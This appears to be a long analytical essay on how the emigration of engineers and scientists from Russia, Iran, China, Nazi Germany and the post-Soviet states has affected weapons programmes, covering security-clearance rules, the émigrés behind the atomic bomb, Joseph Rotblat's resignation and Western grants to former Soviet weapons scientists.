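# Engineers who leave authoritarian and wartime states, and the effect on military and AI capability

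## How an engineer's departure could change a state's military strength

Engineers and scientists have left Russia, Iran and China for political and moral reasons, and others have left countries at war, such as Ukraine and Israel. Economists call the net loss of highly skilled people through emigration *brain drain*. Their research on migration mostly concerns wages, jobs and growth. It has largely overlooked national security, as Nice (2024) observed in *Meeting US Defense Science and Engineering Workforce Needs*. The military question is whether an engineer's departure from Moscow, Tehran or Beijing makes any missile, drone or AI system at home worse, and whether it makes any such system abroad better.

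An engineer's departure alone reveals little about its effect on a state's military strength, as one case from the US border shows. In late December 2022 a Russian man arrived at the border with Mexico with his family, asked for asylum and offered military information. According to a border agency report quoted in the Yahoo News article *Ex-Russian military bomber engineer seeks asylum at U.S. border, offers military secrets*, he said he was a civil engineer who had worked from 2018 to 2021 at the Tupolev plant in Kazan, which builds the Tu-160 strategic bomber. Officials spent about a week and a half checking his story and then passed him to the FBI. One military official most wanted to know whether Russia had refitted the bomber to fire hypersonic missiles. Daniel Hoffman, a retired CIA officer, expected little from the man because whatever he knew was "all historical".

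This engineer's departure from the country probably did not reduce bomber production, because he had left the plant more than a year earlier. The United States gained some information that will become outdated, but not an aircraft designer.

### From a departure to a weapon

Five things decide whether a departure changes what a state can build:

1. How many people leave, and how good they are. Researchers call the ways in which leavers differ from stayers (in skill, age or politics, for example) *emigrant selection*.
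2. Whether the leavers did military work, or would have done it had they stayed. Much software and AI work is *dual-use*, meaning useful for both civilian and military purposes, so people who never held a defence job can count too.
3. Whether the state can replace them with other people, more money or foreign technology.
4. Whether the receiving country can put them to work on anything of military value.
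5. Whether they go home again, and what they have learned by then.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 engineers leave a country in a year, and fifty of them worked on weapons or would soon have done so. The state fills forty of those fifty places, so its weapons programmes end the year ten engineers short. Abroad, three of the fifty find jobs that help their new country's armed forces. The total of 1,000 is not enough to work out either the loss of ten or the gain of three.

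When an engineer emigrates, the home country's loss need not equal the host country's gain. If a missile designer leaves his bureau and ends up driving a taxi in Tbilisi, his departure weakens the bureau without helping another country's weapons program. An engineer who goes home after ten years at a foreign chip company may return with more expertise than she had when she left.

The effect on military strength depends as much on the kind of engineer who leaves as on the number. If a country loses 30,000 of its 300,000 web developers, shops and banks pay more for worse websites, but the army may not notice for years. If it loses ten of its sixty warhead designers, a loss 3,000 times smaller by headcount, it may lose the only people who remember why a component has a particular shape, and it cannot advertise abroad for replacements. Over a decade, though, losing the web developers could do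 more military harm, because the state can train new warhead designers, while a smaller software industry means lower tax revenue, fewer teachers and fewer candidates for military recruiters.

People who leave a country are rarely typical of their profession. *Brain Drain and Brain Gain in Russia* (2020) covers some 659,000 researchers who published with a Russian address between 1996 and April 2020. Only 5.2% of them had moved between countries, but they were linked to 28% of the publications. Some of that gap comes from the method, because researchers who publish often have more chances to list addresses in two countries, and the mobile group includes people who came to Russia as well as people who left. Still, at least some of the gap is probably real.

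A country may also lose less when people leave because its stronger scientists tend to stay. Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*, linked recipients of US science and engineering doctorates to their later papers and patents. Graduates who stayed at least five years published 2.5% more in that period than those who left, and their papers led to patents on the same discovery 16.7% more often. The team interprets this as a sign that the stronger scientists stay, but cannot rule out that working in the United States made them stronger.

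The same study is one of the few to measure what a receiving country gains. Shvadron and colleagues looked at which countries' patent owners cite a scientist's papers. Owners in the destination country made about 2% of the world's patent citations to work that emigrants published before leaving the United States, and about 10% of those to work published after the move. The American share fell from 70% to 50%. So some of the benefit moves with the scientist, but less than one might expect. The result applies only loosely to weapons, because arms makers keep much of their best work out of patents.

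### Two rates and what they hide

The *net migration rate* is arrivals minus departures in a year, divided by the size of the group. *Arab Spring's Impact on Science* (2025) uses it for scholars in this form:

$$NMR = \frac{I - E}{N}$$

The net migration rate of scholars is (*I* − *E*) / *N*, where *I* is the number who enter a country in a year, *E* is the number who leave, and *N* is the total number of scholars there. If a country has 20,000 active researchers, and 300 arrive and 900 leave in a year, its rate is (300 − 900) / 20,000, or −3%. If 900 had arrived, the rate would have been zero, even if everyone who left was a rocket engineer and everyone who arrived was a linguist.

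The *stay rate* is the share of people who came to a country to study or work who still live there after a set number of years. If 200 foreign students finish doctorates in a country in 2018 and 150 of them live there in 2023, the five-year stay rate is 75%.

The real American figure is close to that. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a US government agency, followed people who held temporary visas when they earned US doctorates in 2017–19. In NCSES's *Most U.S.-Trained Science and Engineering Doctorate Recipients on Temporary Visas* (2025), 32,650 of them lived in the United States in 2023 and 11,800 lived elsewhere, a stay rate of 73%. The breakdown in NCSES's *U.S. stay rates for S&E doctorates holding temporary U.S. visas* (2026) varies enormously by citizenship: 97% for Iranians, 83% for Chinese and 50% for South Koreans. Among people who graduated about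 five years earlier, the rates were 96%, 85% and 45%. (The higher Chinese figure for the older group does not mean that anyone came back to America. They are different people.)

A stay rate is evidence about whether emigrants return, but not about any earlier step in the chain. The 97% stay rate for Iranian graduates is compatible with a large or small outflow from Iran, because it excludes every engineer who never studied in the United States.

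### How researchers count people who leave

Surveys that ask people where they live or plan to live tend to miss those who have left. The NCSES stay rates come from such a survey. Shvadron and colleagues point out that it samples around 10% of past graduates in each round, includes fewer of those who live abroad, and gets fewer replies from them. It therefore undercounts leavers unless statisticians weight the answers well. Questions about plans have another weakness, because students answer them before they have stayed or left. In this case, the survey agrees with publication data. Shvadron and colleagues used publications to find that the share of graduates who left within five years was about a quarter of the foreign share of graduates, which is close to the 27% of visa holders whom NCSES found living elsewhere.

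Border agencies and ministries count events for their own purposes, such as crossings, arrests and applications, and readers mistake these for counts of emigrants. The Moscow Times (2022) reported that US authorities processed 21,763 Russian asylum requests in the year to September 2022. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2023) gave what looks like the same count, "more than 21,700", as the number of Russians whom officers stopped entering from Mexico. These are different measures, since a person can cross without requesting asylum or be stopped twice, and neither identifies engineers. Estimates of total emigration are even less certain. Novaya Gazeta Europe cited an estimate by independent researchers that about 800,000 people could have left Russia in 2022, while Masri, in *Escaping Russia for the United States, via Mexico*, gave the range of estimates since the invasion as hundreds of thousands to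 several million.

The newest method tracks people through digital traces, such as the addresses on scientific papers or the locations on user profiles, as in a study of Russian developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. These traces cover huge numbers of people with little effort, but they lag behind actual moves. A scholar who left Ukraine or Russia in 2014 might not show a new address until 2015 or later. *Frontlines and faultlines* (2026) re-ran its models with the break one year later to check whether this lag affected the results.

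Address records can also make different histories look the same. *International Scientific Migration and Collaboration Patterns Following a Bibliometrics Line of Investigation* (2012) describes two routes of migration that leave an identical pattern of addresses. *Implications of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine for the international mobility* (2026) reports faulty address records in the publication database Scopus. It also found that, at Ukraine's National Academy of Sciences, the number of scholars who held a foreign post alongside their Ukrainian one grew more strongly in the first two years of the full-scale invasion than the number who counted as internationally mobile. Treating each foreign address as a departure therefore overstates how many people left. The count is also wrong when Scopus merges two people with the same name in different countries into one profile, because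 they then look like one person who migrated. Scopus reports 98.1% precision in telling authors apart, but only about 5% of the Russian researchers had moved at all, so even a small share of such errors could noticeably inflate the number of migrants.

The worst gap in publication data, for this subject, is that they omit engineers whose employers forbid them to publish. If such an engineer emigrates and starts to publish, she appears in the data as a new author with no earlier country.

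### Why an émigré often cannot do defence work at once

Most countries reserve classified work for their own citizens. In the United States, a federal rule in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, says a company with classified contracts "must make every effort" to keep non-citizens out of duties that may require classified information. The government can grant a non-citizen a Limited Access Authorization if the person has rare skills that a specific contract urgently needs and no suitable citizen is readily available. Even then, the person may not see Top Secret material, nuclear weapons data or intelligence. The person also may not see anything that US officials have not approved for release to their own country, so a citizen of Russia, Iran or China could see very little.

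Immigrants who become citizens are formally as eligible as anyone else for a *security clearance*, the official permission to see secret information, according to ClearanceJobs (2020), a recruitment site for cleared workers. But an immigrant must usually hold permanent residence (a "green card") for five years first, and Nice notes that per-country caps on employment-based green cards most affect Indians and Chinese. Investigators then look at ties abroad, which an engineer with parents in Tehran cannot avoid. The investigations may be getting faster, though this would not shorten the wait for citizenship. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, quoted an official who described using AI for "little tiny decisions" that then go to a human.

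Export rules also cover unclassified work. Under the US arms regulations, as reprinted by CustomsMobile, a company that gives technical data on a weapon to a foreign person inside the United States has made a "deemed export" and needs a licence. According to the eCFR, this requirement covers oral and visual disclosure as well as documents. Another clause, also on CustomsMobile, makes the release an export to every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship. If a Russian engineer who later became an Armenian citizen sees a drawing of a weapon's guidance system at a design meeting in Ohio, the company has exported it to both Armenia and Russia. Commerce Department rules apply a similar idea to dual-use technology. *Deemed Export*, a guide from the US national laboratory SLAC, lists reading plans and hands-on training among the possible releases.

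US arms-export law stops treating immigrants as foreign persons once they have a green card or asylum, so an émigré engineer can often join unclassified weapons work years before becoming eligible for a security clearance.

In 2026 the US government extended the approach to AI. Graylin and Rosenwasser recount that on 12 June the Commerce Department directed the AI company Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a possible way around the models' cyber safeguards. The order also applied inside the United States, so it covered an émigré researcher in San Francisco as well as a customer abroad. In *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Khawam and Schnabel (2026) argue that AI companies could protect their secrets and still recruit foreigners by vetting individuals according to risk.

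### How much of the US defence workforce is foreign-born

Despite these barriers, American defence work relies heavily on people born elsewhere. Nice estimates that 37% of workers with advanced science and engineering degrees on Pentagon-funded projects are foreign-born, compared with 14% of the whole population. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has published an older, higher figure of 50% for such workers across the defence industrial base, and the National Academies' *International Talent Programs in the Changing Global Environment* (2024) repeats it. The two estimates cover different groups, and the lower one is more clearly tied to military funding. Neither measures how many of these workers are political émigrés. "Foreign-born" includes people who arrived as children, and India is one of the two largest sources of skilled foreign-born staff in strategically important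 industries.

Government statistics fit the citizenship rules well. NCSES's *STEM workforce and the educational attainment, citizenship status, and country or economy* (2026) reports that in 2023 immigrants made up 26.6% of science and technology workers in professional and technical services, 21.5% in manufacturing and 13.0% in public administration. Of these immigrants, 46% in professional services, 43% in manufacturing and only 18% in public administration were not citizens. The gap is wide, although the categories are broad (public administration includes city halls, and the count includes technicians without degrees). Immigrants make up a larger share of workers with doctorates. NCSES data for 2021 put them at 42.8% of doctorate holders in science and engineering occupations, including 57.6% of computer and mathematical scientists and 55.5% of engineers.

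Engineers in this workforce usually came through an American university, a work visa and a green card, and most could not have come straight from a foreign weapons bureau. In *Brain Freeze*, Clemens, Neufeld and Nice (2025) warn that new federal policies aim to sharply restrict entry to this route. They consider a lasting fall of one third in foreign science and engineering graduates from US universities. That would also reduce the number of engineers from Tehran or Beijing who apply for a security clearance.

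## Germany after 1933: the dismissed scientists and the atomic bomb

On 7 April 1933, just over two months after Hitler took power, his government passed the Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service. Most professors were civil servants, and further ordinances extended the law to other university staff. Paragraph 3 forced officials "not of Aryan descent" into retirement, and a decree applied this to anyone with even one Jewish grandparent. Paragraph 4 let the state dismiss anyone whose past politics cast doubt on their loyalty. Officials who had been in office since August 1914, fought at the front or lost a father or son in the First World War could stay, until the government revoked the exemption in 1935. Some left while the exemption still protected them, including the Nobel laureates James Franck and Fritz Haber.

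The sociologist Edward Hartshorne counted 1,111 dismissals in 1933 and 1934, about 15% of Germany's 7,266 university researchers. Fabian Waldinger's *Quality Matters* (2010) found that mathematics lost 18.3% of its professors in those two years. His *Peer Effects in Science* (2009) reported losses of 13.6% in physics and 13.1% in chemistry.

Many of the dismissed scientists first took temporary posts in nearby European countries and moved on when the German army arrived. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, traced the 93 chemists whom German and Austrian universities dismissed by 1941. Of these, 26 later worked in the United States, 26 in Britain, and smaller groups in Latin America, Turkey and Palestine. Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues (2024), in *Persecution and Escape*, estimated that an academic with ten more ties to colleagues who had emigrated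 by the start of 1935 was 5 percentage points more likely to emigrate by 1939, usually to the same countries. They also found that 94% of academics of Jewish origin escaped the Holocaust.

### Why economists treat the dismissals as an experiment

It is usually hard to measure how a scientist's departure affects the colleagues left behind, because the scientist may have left a department that was already in decline. In 1933 the Nazi government dismissed scientists for their ancestry or politics, which had nothing to do with their departments' prospects. The losses were also uneven. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematics professors and Berlin lost 5 of 13, while 15 of the 33 mathematics departments lost nobody. Economists call this a natural experiment because they can compare the departments that lost people with those that did not, before and after the dismissals, under the same regime.

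The method assumes that, without the dismissals, both groups of departments would have developed in much the same way. Waldinger looked for other explanations, such as changes in funding or the number of ardent Nazis in a department, and concluded that they were unlikely to account for the results. The method still works if the dismissed scientists were more productive than average, as they were. They made up 18% of the mathematicians but had produced 47% of the work, weighted by citations, which is an extreme case of emigrant selection.

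*Quality Matters* covers all 690 people who earned a mathematics doctorate in Germany between 1923 and 1938. After the dismissals, departments could not fill most of the vacant posts quickly, so students in places like Göttingen had weaker teachers. An increase of one standard deviation in faculty quality (a typical gap between departments) raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, against an average of 24%, and the chance of ever becoming a full professor by 10 points, against an average of 19%. A state that expels its professors therefore also loses part of the next generation of mathematicians, though only a few of these students would ever have worked on weapons.

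In *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger followed physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all 33 German universities from 1925 to 1938 and found no sign that those who stayed became less productive after losing good colleagues in their department. Losing a co-author of average quality did reduce a scientist's output, by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry, but only if the two had written together within the previous four years. The published version (2012) also found that even the very best scientists did not raise the output of those around them.

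This seems to conflict with another finding, that departments with dismissals produced much less for a long time. Moser and colleagues attribute the decline to universities replacing the dismissed scientists with weaker ones. The remaining staff worked about as well as before.

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger 2016) compares this loss with the Allied bombing of university buildings. In the short run, losing 10% of its scientific talent reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10% of its buildings and equipment reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations. Departments recovered from the damage to buildings and equipment, but the effect of losing scientists lasted.

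This result does not establish a rule about weapons programmes. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) point out in *The returns to physical capital* that it fits generic equipment, which a university can buy again. Nobody can buy a uranium enrichment plant on the open market. Waldinger also measures academic papers and careers, not weapons. Even for science as a whole, he cites work suggesting that the dismissals contributed only mildly to America overtaking Germany.

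### What the chemists added in the United States

Moser and colleagues studied what the United States gained from the émigrés, and chose chemistry because chemists patent much of what they invent. Their data cover about 1.37 million US patents by American inventors between 1920 and 1970, in 166 technology classes where German or Austrian academic chemists had patented. They compared the 60 classes that included a patent by an émigré to the United States with the other 106. They excluded the émigrés' own patents to measure only patenting by other American inventors.

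| Technology classes | Patents per class and year before 1933 | After 1933 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With émigré patents | 149.3 | 287.3 | +138.0 |
| With patents by other German chemists only | 218.4 | 248.6 | +30.2 |

The full estimate comes from this equation:

$$P_{ct} = \alpha + \beta\,(E_c \times D_t) + \gamma' X_{ct} + \delta_t + f_c + \varepsilon_{ct}$$

$P_{ct}$ is the number of patents by American inventors in class *c* in year *t*. $E_c$ is 1 for émigré classes, and $D_t$ is 1 once the dismissals had begun (1933 for Germany, 1938 for Austria). $X_{ct}$ holds three controls: patents by foreigners from countries that took in no dismissed chemists, the age of the class, and whether competing firms had pooled their patents. $\delta_t$ and $f_c$ account for anything common to all classes in a year or fixed within a class, and $\varepsilon_{ct}$ is the remaining error. $\beta$ is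 the number of extra patents per class and year in émigré fields. It is 105.2 without the controls and 75.4 with them, and the latter is 31% of the comparison average of 240.9.

The émigrés might have moved into fields that were about to grow anyway. To account for this, the team predicted the émigrés' later fields from those in which the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, because chemists in Weimar Germany did not choose research topics based on what would grow in 1950s America. The estimate rose to 71%. One reason may be that anti-Semitism shut émigrés out of the more promising areas. The chemical firm DuPont, for example, turned away Carl Neuberg, a founder of biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish. Errors in measuring the émigrés' fields may also have lowered the earlier estimate. Neither figure is very firm, because many of the yearly estimates were no longer statistically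 significant when the team gave each class its own time trend.

Most of the gain came from newcomers, many of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes, rather than from established inventors becoming more productive. The yearly effects were largest in the 1950s and early 1960s, long after the war. Moser and colleagues say that émigré physicists' work is difficult to measure with patents because so much of it was classified. The delay therefore doesn't show that the dismissed scientists contributed little to weapons research by 1945. For physics, the evidence is a history of particular people.

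### How émigrés started the bomb

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard left Berlin just before the civil service law. In London in September 1933, he had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each split atom releases neutrons that split more atoms, but he did not know of an element in which it would work. The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found one in Berlin in December 1938, when they bombarded uranium with neutrons and got lighter elements. Two refugees explained the result. Lise Meitner, Hahn's longtime collaborator, had fled Germany that summer, and her nephew Otto Frisch had lost his post in Hamburg in 1933.

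By 1939 Szilard was in New York and feared that Germany would build a bomb. He and Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian émigré, persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter of warning to President Roosevelt. It reached Roosevelt in October. In response, the government set up an advisory committee and provided a few thousand dollars, but did not start a bomb programme.

The decisive calculation was made in Birmingham, where Frisch had moved. As an enemy alien he could not join the university's secret radar research, so he worked on fission. In March 1940 he and Rudolf Peierls, a Berlin-born physicist who had been in England on a fellowship in 1933 and stayed, worked out how much pure uranium-235 (the rare form of uranium that splits most readily) a bomb would need. Physicists had mostly assumed it would take tons. Their answer of about half a kilogram was far too low, since a bare sphere needs about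 50 kilograms, but it correctly implied that a bomb would be small enough for an aircraft to carry. The Frisch–Peierls memorandum led the British government to set up a committee, which reported in the summer of 1941 that a bomb was feasible. The report helped to persuade the US government to start the programme that became the Manhattan Project.

Émigrés then filled many of the senior scientific posts. Hans Bethe, who had lost his university job in Tübingen in 1933, ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Becker and colleagues illustrate the émigrés' contribution with two pictures of the project's key scientists, one complete and one without émigrés from Europe. About a dozen of some forty names are missing from the second, among them Bethe, Szilard, Wigner, Edward Teller, John von Neumann and Enrico Fermi. However, the list comes from Wikipedia,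 and not everyone missing from the second picture was a refugee from Hitler. Maria Goeppert-Mayer, for example, had moved to America with her American husband in 1930.

The wartime governments relaxed their citizenship rules to recruit these scientists. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989, the Polish physicist recalled that a policeman came to his lodgings in Liverpool in 1943 to process naturalisation papers he had never applied for. James Chadwick, who led the British team, explained that the Americans would accept only British subjects, because they trusted British intelligence to vet anyone Britain naturalised. Rotblat refused because he meant to go home to Poland, and General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, made an exception for him.

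Vetting by citizenship did not work well. Klaus Fuchs, a German Communist who had fled in 1933 and become a naturalised British citizen, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb while a member of the British team.

### Did Germany lose the bomb by expelling its physicists?

According to the popular account, Hitler expelled the people who could have built him a bomb. The strongest support for this is the list of those expelled, and some episodes also fit. Szilard, for example, suspected that traces of boron were spoiling the graphite in early American reactor experiments, and he pressed manufacturers for a purer product. In Heidelberg, Walther Bothe measured graphite in 1941 and found that it absorbed too many neutrons, and the German project relied on scarce heavy water from Norway instead.

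Germany still had enough physicists to start a uranium project. Its army began one in 1939, with Werner Heisenberg, Hahn and Bothe among the scientists. Waldinger notes that the "German Physics" movement, which wanted to purge physics of Jewish ideas, never had much influence on working physicists.

The historian Mark Walker, who worked through the project's records, emphasizes the army's priorities. Until late 1941 German planners expected a short war, in which a weapon that took years to build would be of no use. When the advance into the Soviet Union stalled, the army reviewed the project, concluded that a bomb could not affect the outcome of the war, and in 1942 handed the research to a civilian body. An army report from February 1942 estimated that a bomb needed 10 to 100 kilograms of fissile material, a better estimate than Frisch and Peierls had made. Heisenberg's own understanding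 is less clear. When he heard about Hiroshima, he first guessed that a bomb needed about a ton. The whole German effort cost perhaps a thousandth of the roughly $2 billion that the United States spent.

The American effort had the émigrés, and no bombs fell on its factories, yet it did not test a weapon until ten weeks after Germany surrendered. Germany would probably not have had a bomb in time even if every dismissed physicist had stayed and worked on one.

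Refugee scientists feared Germany more than their hosts did, so they pushed the British and American governments to act. The physicists who remained in Germany had no such fear and pushed their own government much less. The expulsions therefore probably did more to bring about the Allied bomb than to prevent a German one.

### Joseph Rotblat's resignation

Rotblat also joined because he feared a German bomb. He arrived at Los Alamos in January 1944, and the size of the American effort soon made him doubt that Germany could match it while fighting a war. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay he published in 1985, describes a dinner at the Chadwicks' house that March where Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, but he felt that this was a betrayal of an ally whose soldiers were dying by the thousand to hold down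 the German army. Niels Bohr talked to him about the danger of a nuclear arms race after the war.

Rotblat did not leave at once. The biography *Joseph Rotblat* reprints his statement that he could not be sure the Germans would not find a shortcut. Late in 1944 he learned that they had given up their project long before, and he asked to go home.

Chadwick passed on the request and returned to tell Rotblat that intelligence officers had a thick file accusing him of spying. According to the file, Rotblat planned to return to England, fly to Soviet-held Poland, parachute in and hand over the secrets of the bomb. He had been meeting someone in Santa Fe for a private reason, with Chadwick's permission but against security rules. The agents had invented conversations on specific dates, which he could easily disprove. The intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade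 Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official reason was worry about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. He sailed on Christmas Eve 1944. A box with all his research notes and letters vanished on the train to New York, and nobody ever found it.

Rotblat gathered from conversations before and long after he left why others with the same doubts had stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan. Others agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. He thought these groups together were a minority, and that most of the scientists were content to let other people decide what to do with their work.

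Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. Counting only resignations leaves out people who refused to join, such as Meitner, who turned down an invitation to Los Alamos. Either kind of refusal affects a weapon only if the employer cannot easily fill the gap, which depends on what economists call *replaceability*. Rotblat had been measuring the gamma rays that fission gives off. By his own account, the hardest remaining problem was the shaped explosive charges that had to squeeze the bomb's core evenly, which he said was not his field. He was also ordered to keep quiet, so his example could not persuade anyone else to leave. Los Alamos tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945, less than seven months after he sailed.

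## Soviet weapons scientists after 1991

After 1991, Russia had more weapons scientists than it could pay. State funding for science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994, according to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's account of a 2004 lecture by Deborah Ball of Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Ganguli's *Saving Soviet Science* (2011) gives examples of researchers earning $7 a month, or even 20 cents, when the average Russian wage was about $26.

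Western governments feared that desperate specialists would sell their skills to states seeking nuclear, missile or biological weapons, and this worried them more than Russia's loss of expertise.

### Who left science and who left the country

Most of the scientists who left their jobs stayed in Russia. Shiltsev (2025), in *Post-Cold War Diaspora of Russian Particle Physicists*, estimates that about half of Russia's researchers left the profession during the 1990s and 2000s, while about 5%, or 15,000 to 20,000 people, emigrated permanently. A historian of science quoted by The Moscow Times said that 160,000 scientific workers moved to other jobs in 1993 alone, mostly in business. For a scientist earning $26 a month, the best alternative was usually a job at a trading company in the same city.

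Over 40% of the emigrants went to Europe and around 30% to the United States. Between 2,000 and 3,000 were specialists in particle and nuclear physics, astrophysics and related technologies, and Shiltsev estimates that they made up 5–7% of the world's researchers in those fields. These totals are rough. A 30% share implies 4,500 to 6,000 emigrants to the United States, but Ganguli (2014) estimated from the 2000 US census that close to 10,000 Russian scientists and engineers arrived there in the 1990s. The census figure includes engineers, which may explain much of the gap.

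Poverty drove most of this migration, unlike the flight from Germany in 1933. Political motives had mattered more a few years earlier. *Persecution and Migrant Self-Selection* compares people who left the Communist bloc before or around its collapse, who were more likely to be escaping persecution, with those who left later. The earlier migrants were better educated and did better in the job market after they arrived. Ganguli's *Who Leaves and Who Stays?* followed over 15,000 Russian scientists who published in the top Soviet journals just before the collapse. The emigrants were younger, more often men, and more productive than those who stayed.

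The scientists who emigrated were mainly people who published openly. Weapons designers found it harder to leave, because many lived in closed cities and a 1996 law let the state bar anyone who had known its secrets from going abroad for up to five years, or ten in some cases.

### What Soviet mathematicians did to American mathematics

The best evidence on what the emigrants contributed to their new countries comes from mathematics. Soviet and American mathematicians had worked apart for decades because the Soviet authorities opened letters from abroad and restricted travel and publication. The Soviets specialised in differential equations, for example, while the Americans wrote far more on statistics. Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), used this difference in specialities as a natural experiment. They reasoned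 that if the newcomers changed their colleagues' output, the change should be largest among Americans who already worked in the fields the Soviets specialised in.

In one study of 12,224 active Soviet mathematicians, 1,051 emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. Those 336 had published an average of 17.8 papers each between 1978 and 1991, against 8.1 for the mathematicians who stayed. Emigrants to all countries made up about 9% of the Soviet mathematicians but, based on the group averages, had received at least 30% of the citations to work from those years. Germany's dismissed mathematicians were a similarly unusual group. Some of the gap between the Soviet emigrants and those who stayed comes from the study's definitions, because emigrants had to keep publishing after 1992 to be counted, while those who stayed include people who gave up research.

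Borjas and Doran then estimated this equation for American mathematicians:

$$y_{it} = \phi_i + \phi_t + \beta X_{it} + \theta\,(T_t \times \mathrm{Index}_i) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is the number of papers that mathematician *i* published in year *t*. The terms $\phi_i$ and $\phi_t$ control for anything fixed about a person or common to a year, $X_{it}$ is experience, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the error. $T_t$ is 1 from 1992 onwards. $\mathrm{Index}_i$ measures how closely the person's earlier fields matched the Soviet mix, with 0 for no correlation and 1 for a perfect one. The estimate of $\theta$ was −0.133 papers a year, or about 2.2 papers over 1992–2008. The average American mathematician published 6.8 papers over those years, so Borjas and Doran describe the loss as around a third.

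That is the loss for someone who moves from no overlap to complete overlap. Among the ten Americans who published most before 1990, the highest correlation was 0.63, so the typical loss was smaller. It still affected people at the start of their careers. Unemployment among new American mathematics doctorates reached 12% in 1991, and some mathematicians moved to weaker institutions or stopped publishing.

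The émigrés' own papers roughly made up for the fall, but total output did not clearly rise. By contrast, after the German chemists arrived, other Americans patented more in the same fields. A likely reason is that universities have a nearly fixed number of mathematics posts and journals have limited pages, whereas a growing chemical industry could hire both the newcomers and the people they trained. A host country can gain excellent people without producing much more research, at least in the short run.

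### Would weapons scientists work for Iran or North Korea?

Ball and the sociologist Theodore Gerber surveyed over 600 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty institutes in 2002 and 2003. Half had received Western grants, 12% had applied without success and 38% had never applied. Ball and Gerber reported in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005) that about a fifth would consider working in a "rogue" state. According to the Wilson Center account, the figure was 21% and the countries were Iran, Iraq, Syria and North Korea.

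Among grant recipients, 12% were willing to go, compared with 25% of the others. Half the sample was in each group, so these rates average 18.5%, and the 21% must come from a slightly different count. Ball concluded that "the programs work". That is plausible, but the survey cannot prove it because the grants were not awarded at random. Scientists who spoke English, had Western friends or worked at better institutes probably found it easier to get a grant, and may also have been less willing to go regardless of the grant. The State Department paid for the survey to evaluate its own programmes.

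The survey also missed the scientists who worried governments most, those in the nuclear warhead laboratories, because Russia's atomic energy ministry refused access to its institutes. Among the scientists surveyed, those with a background in weapons research were no more or less willing to go than the others, which is some reassurance. Respondents who said they "would consider" going were not committing to it, and far fewer than a fifth of Russian scientists went to work for any of these four countries.

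### Grants to keep scientists at home

In 1993, before most governments had acted, the financier George Soros's International Science Foundation offered $500, about a year's salary, to any scientist in the former Soviet Union who had published at least three papers in recognised journals since 1988 and met a few other conditions. Because the rule was simple, Ganguli could compare scientists who just qualified, whose third paper dated from 1988, with those who just missed out, whose third paper dated from 1987.

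Grants raised output in 1994–97 by 1.9 papers per scientist, from a base of 1.7, and raised the share still publishing in 1998–2002 by 40 percentage points, from a base of 50%. Ganguli's rough estimate is that Soros paid about $100 for each extra paper. These figures are less precise than they look, because crossing the eligibility line raised the chance of getting a grant by only 15 percentage points, so the method multiplies small differences between the groups by more than six. The journal version, *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2017), covers over 28,000 recipients and confirms that the effects lasted.

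The grants Ganguli studied did not significantly change emigration overall, but among Moscow scientists who stayed in research, the share who moved abroad fell by 32 percentage points. A larger grant for the best scientists' teams seems to have increased emigration, perhaps because it kept their publication records strong enough to win jobs abroad. The study covered basic researchers, and nobody has run a comparable test on weapons designers.

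### The International Science and Technology Center

Governments funded civilian work for the weapons scientists through the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow, which the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up in 1992. Teams made up mostly of scientists with weapons experience proposed projects, typically on vaccines, radioactive waste or methods for keeping track of nuclear material. Their own government had to consent before the Center's board chose which projects the donors would fund. The Center paid scientists directly for the days they worked so that institute directors could not keep the money. Its staff could also visit the laboratories and audit the accounts. By 2010 it had funded more than 2,700 projects and about 76,000 scientists with over $850 million, according to WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's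 Greatest Advocates*. That is about $11,000 per scientist, including equipment and travel.

The payments were therefore small and usually for part-time work. American government auditors reported in 2001 that the Center could check the work it paid for but had no authority to monitor what the scientists did with the rest of their time.

The Arms Control Association's *Retooling Efforts to Stop the Proliferation of WMD Expertise* argues that the Center and a similar programme at the US Energy Department drifted from their goal of moving weapons scientists into permanent civilian jobs. Creating jobs was slow and hard to measure, so managers shifted towards short research contracts and reported how many scientists they had "engaged". That total reached tens of thousands, but the programmes never created more than a few thousand jobs. The contracts also tended to go to younger scientists who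 expected to stay in the Russian weapons complex, rather than to the older ones who had lost the most and had the fewest other options. When several American programmes asked separately to visit the same secret sites, Russian security officials took this as confirmation that the real purpose was spying.

Another objection was that the money kept Russian weapons institutes running. One critic argued in the Lincoln Daily News (2011) that this probably cancelled out whatever good the Center had done. A more sympathetic commentator replied that Russia's institutes mattered little to American security compared with those of Iran and North Korea, since the United States and Russia were "not on the verge of war". But aid that stops a designer from moving to Iran can also keep him working on Russian missiles, and the critic's point looks stronger now that Russia has annexed Crimea, which it did in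 2014.

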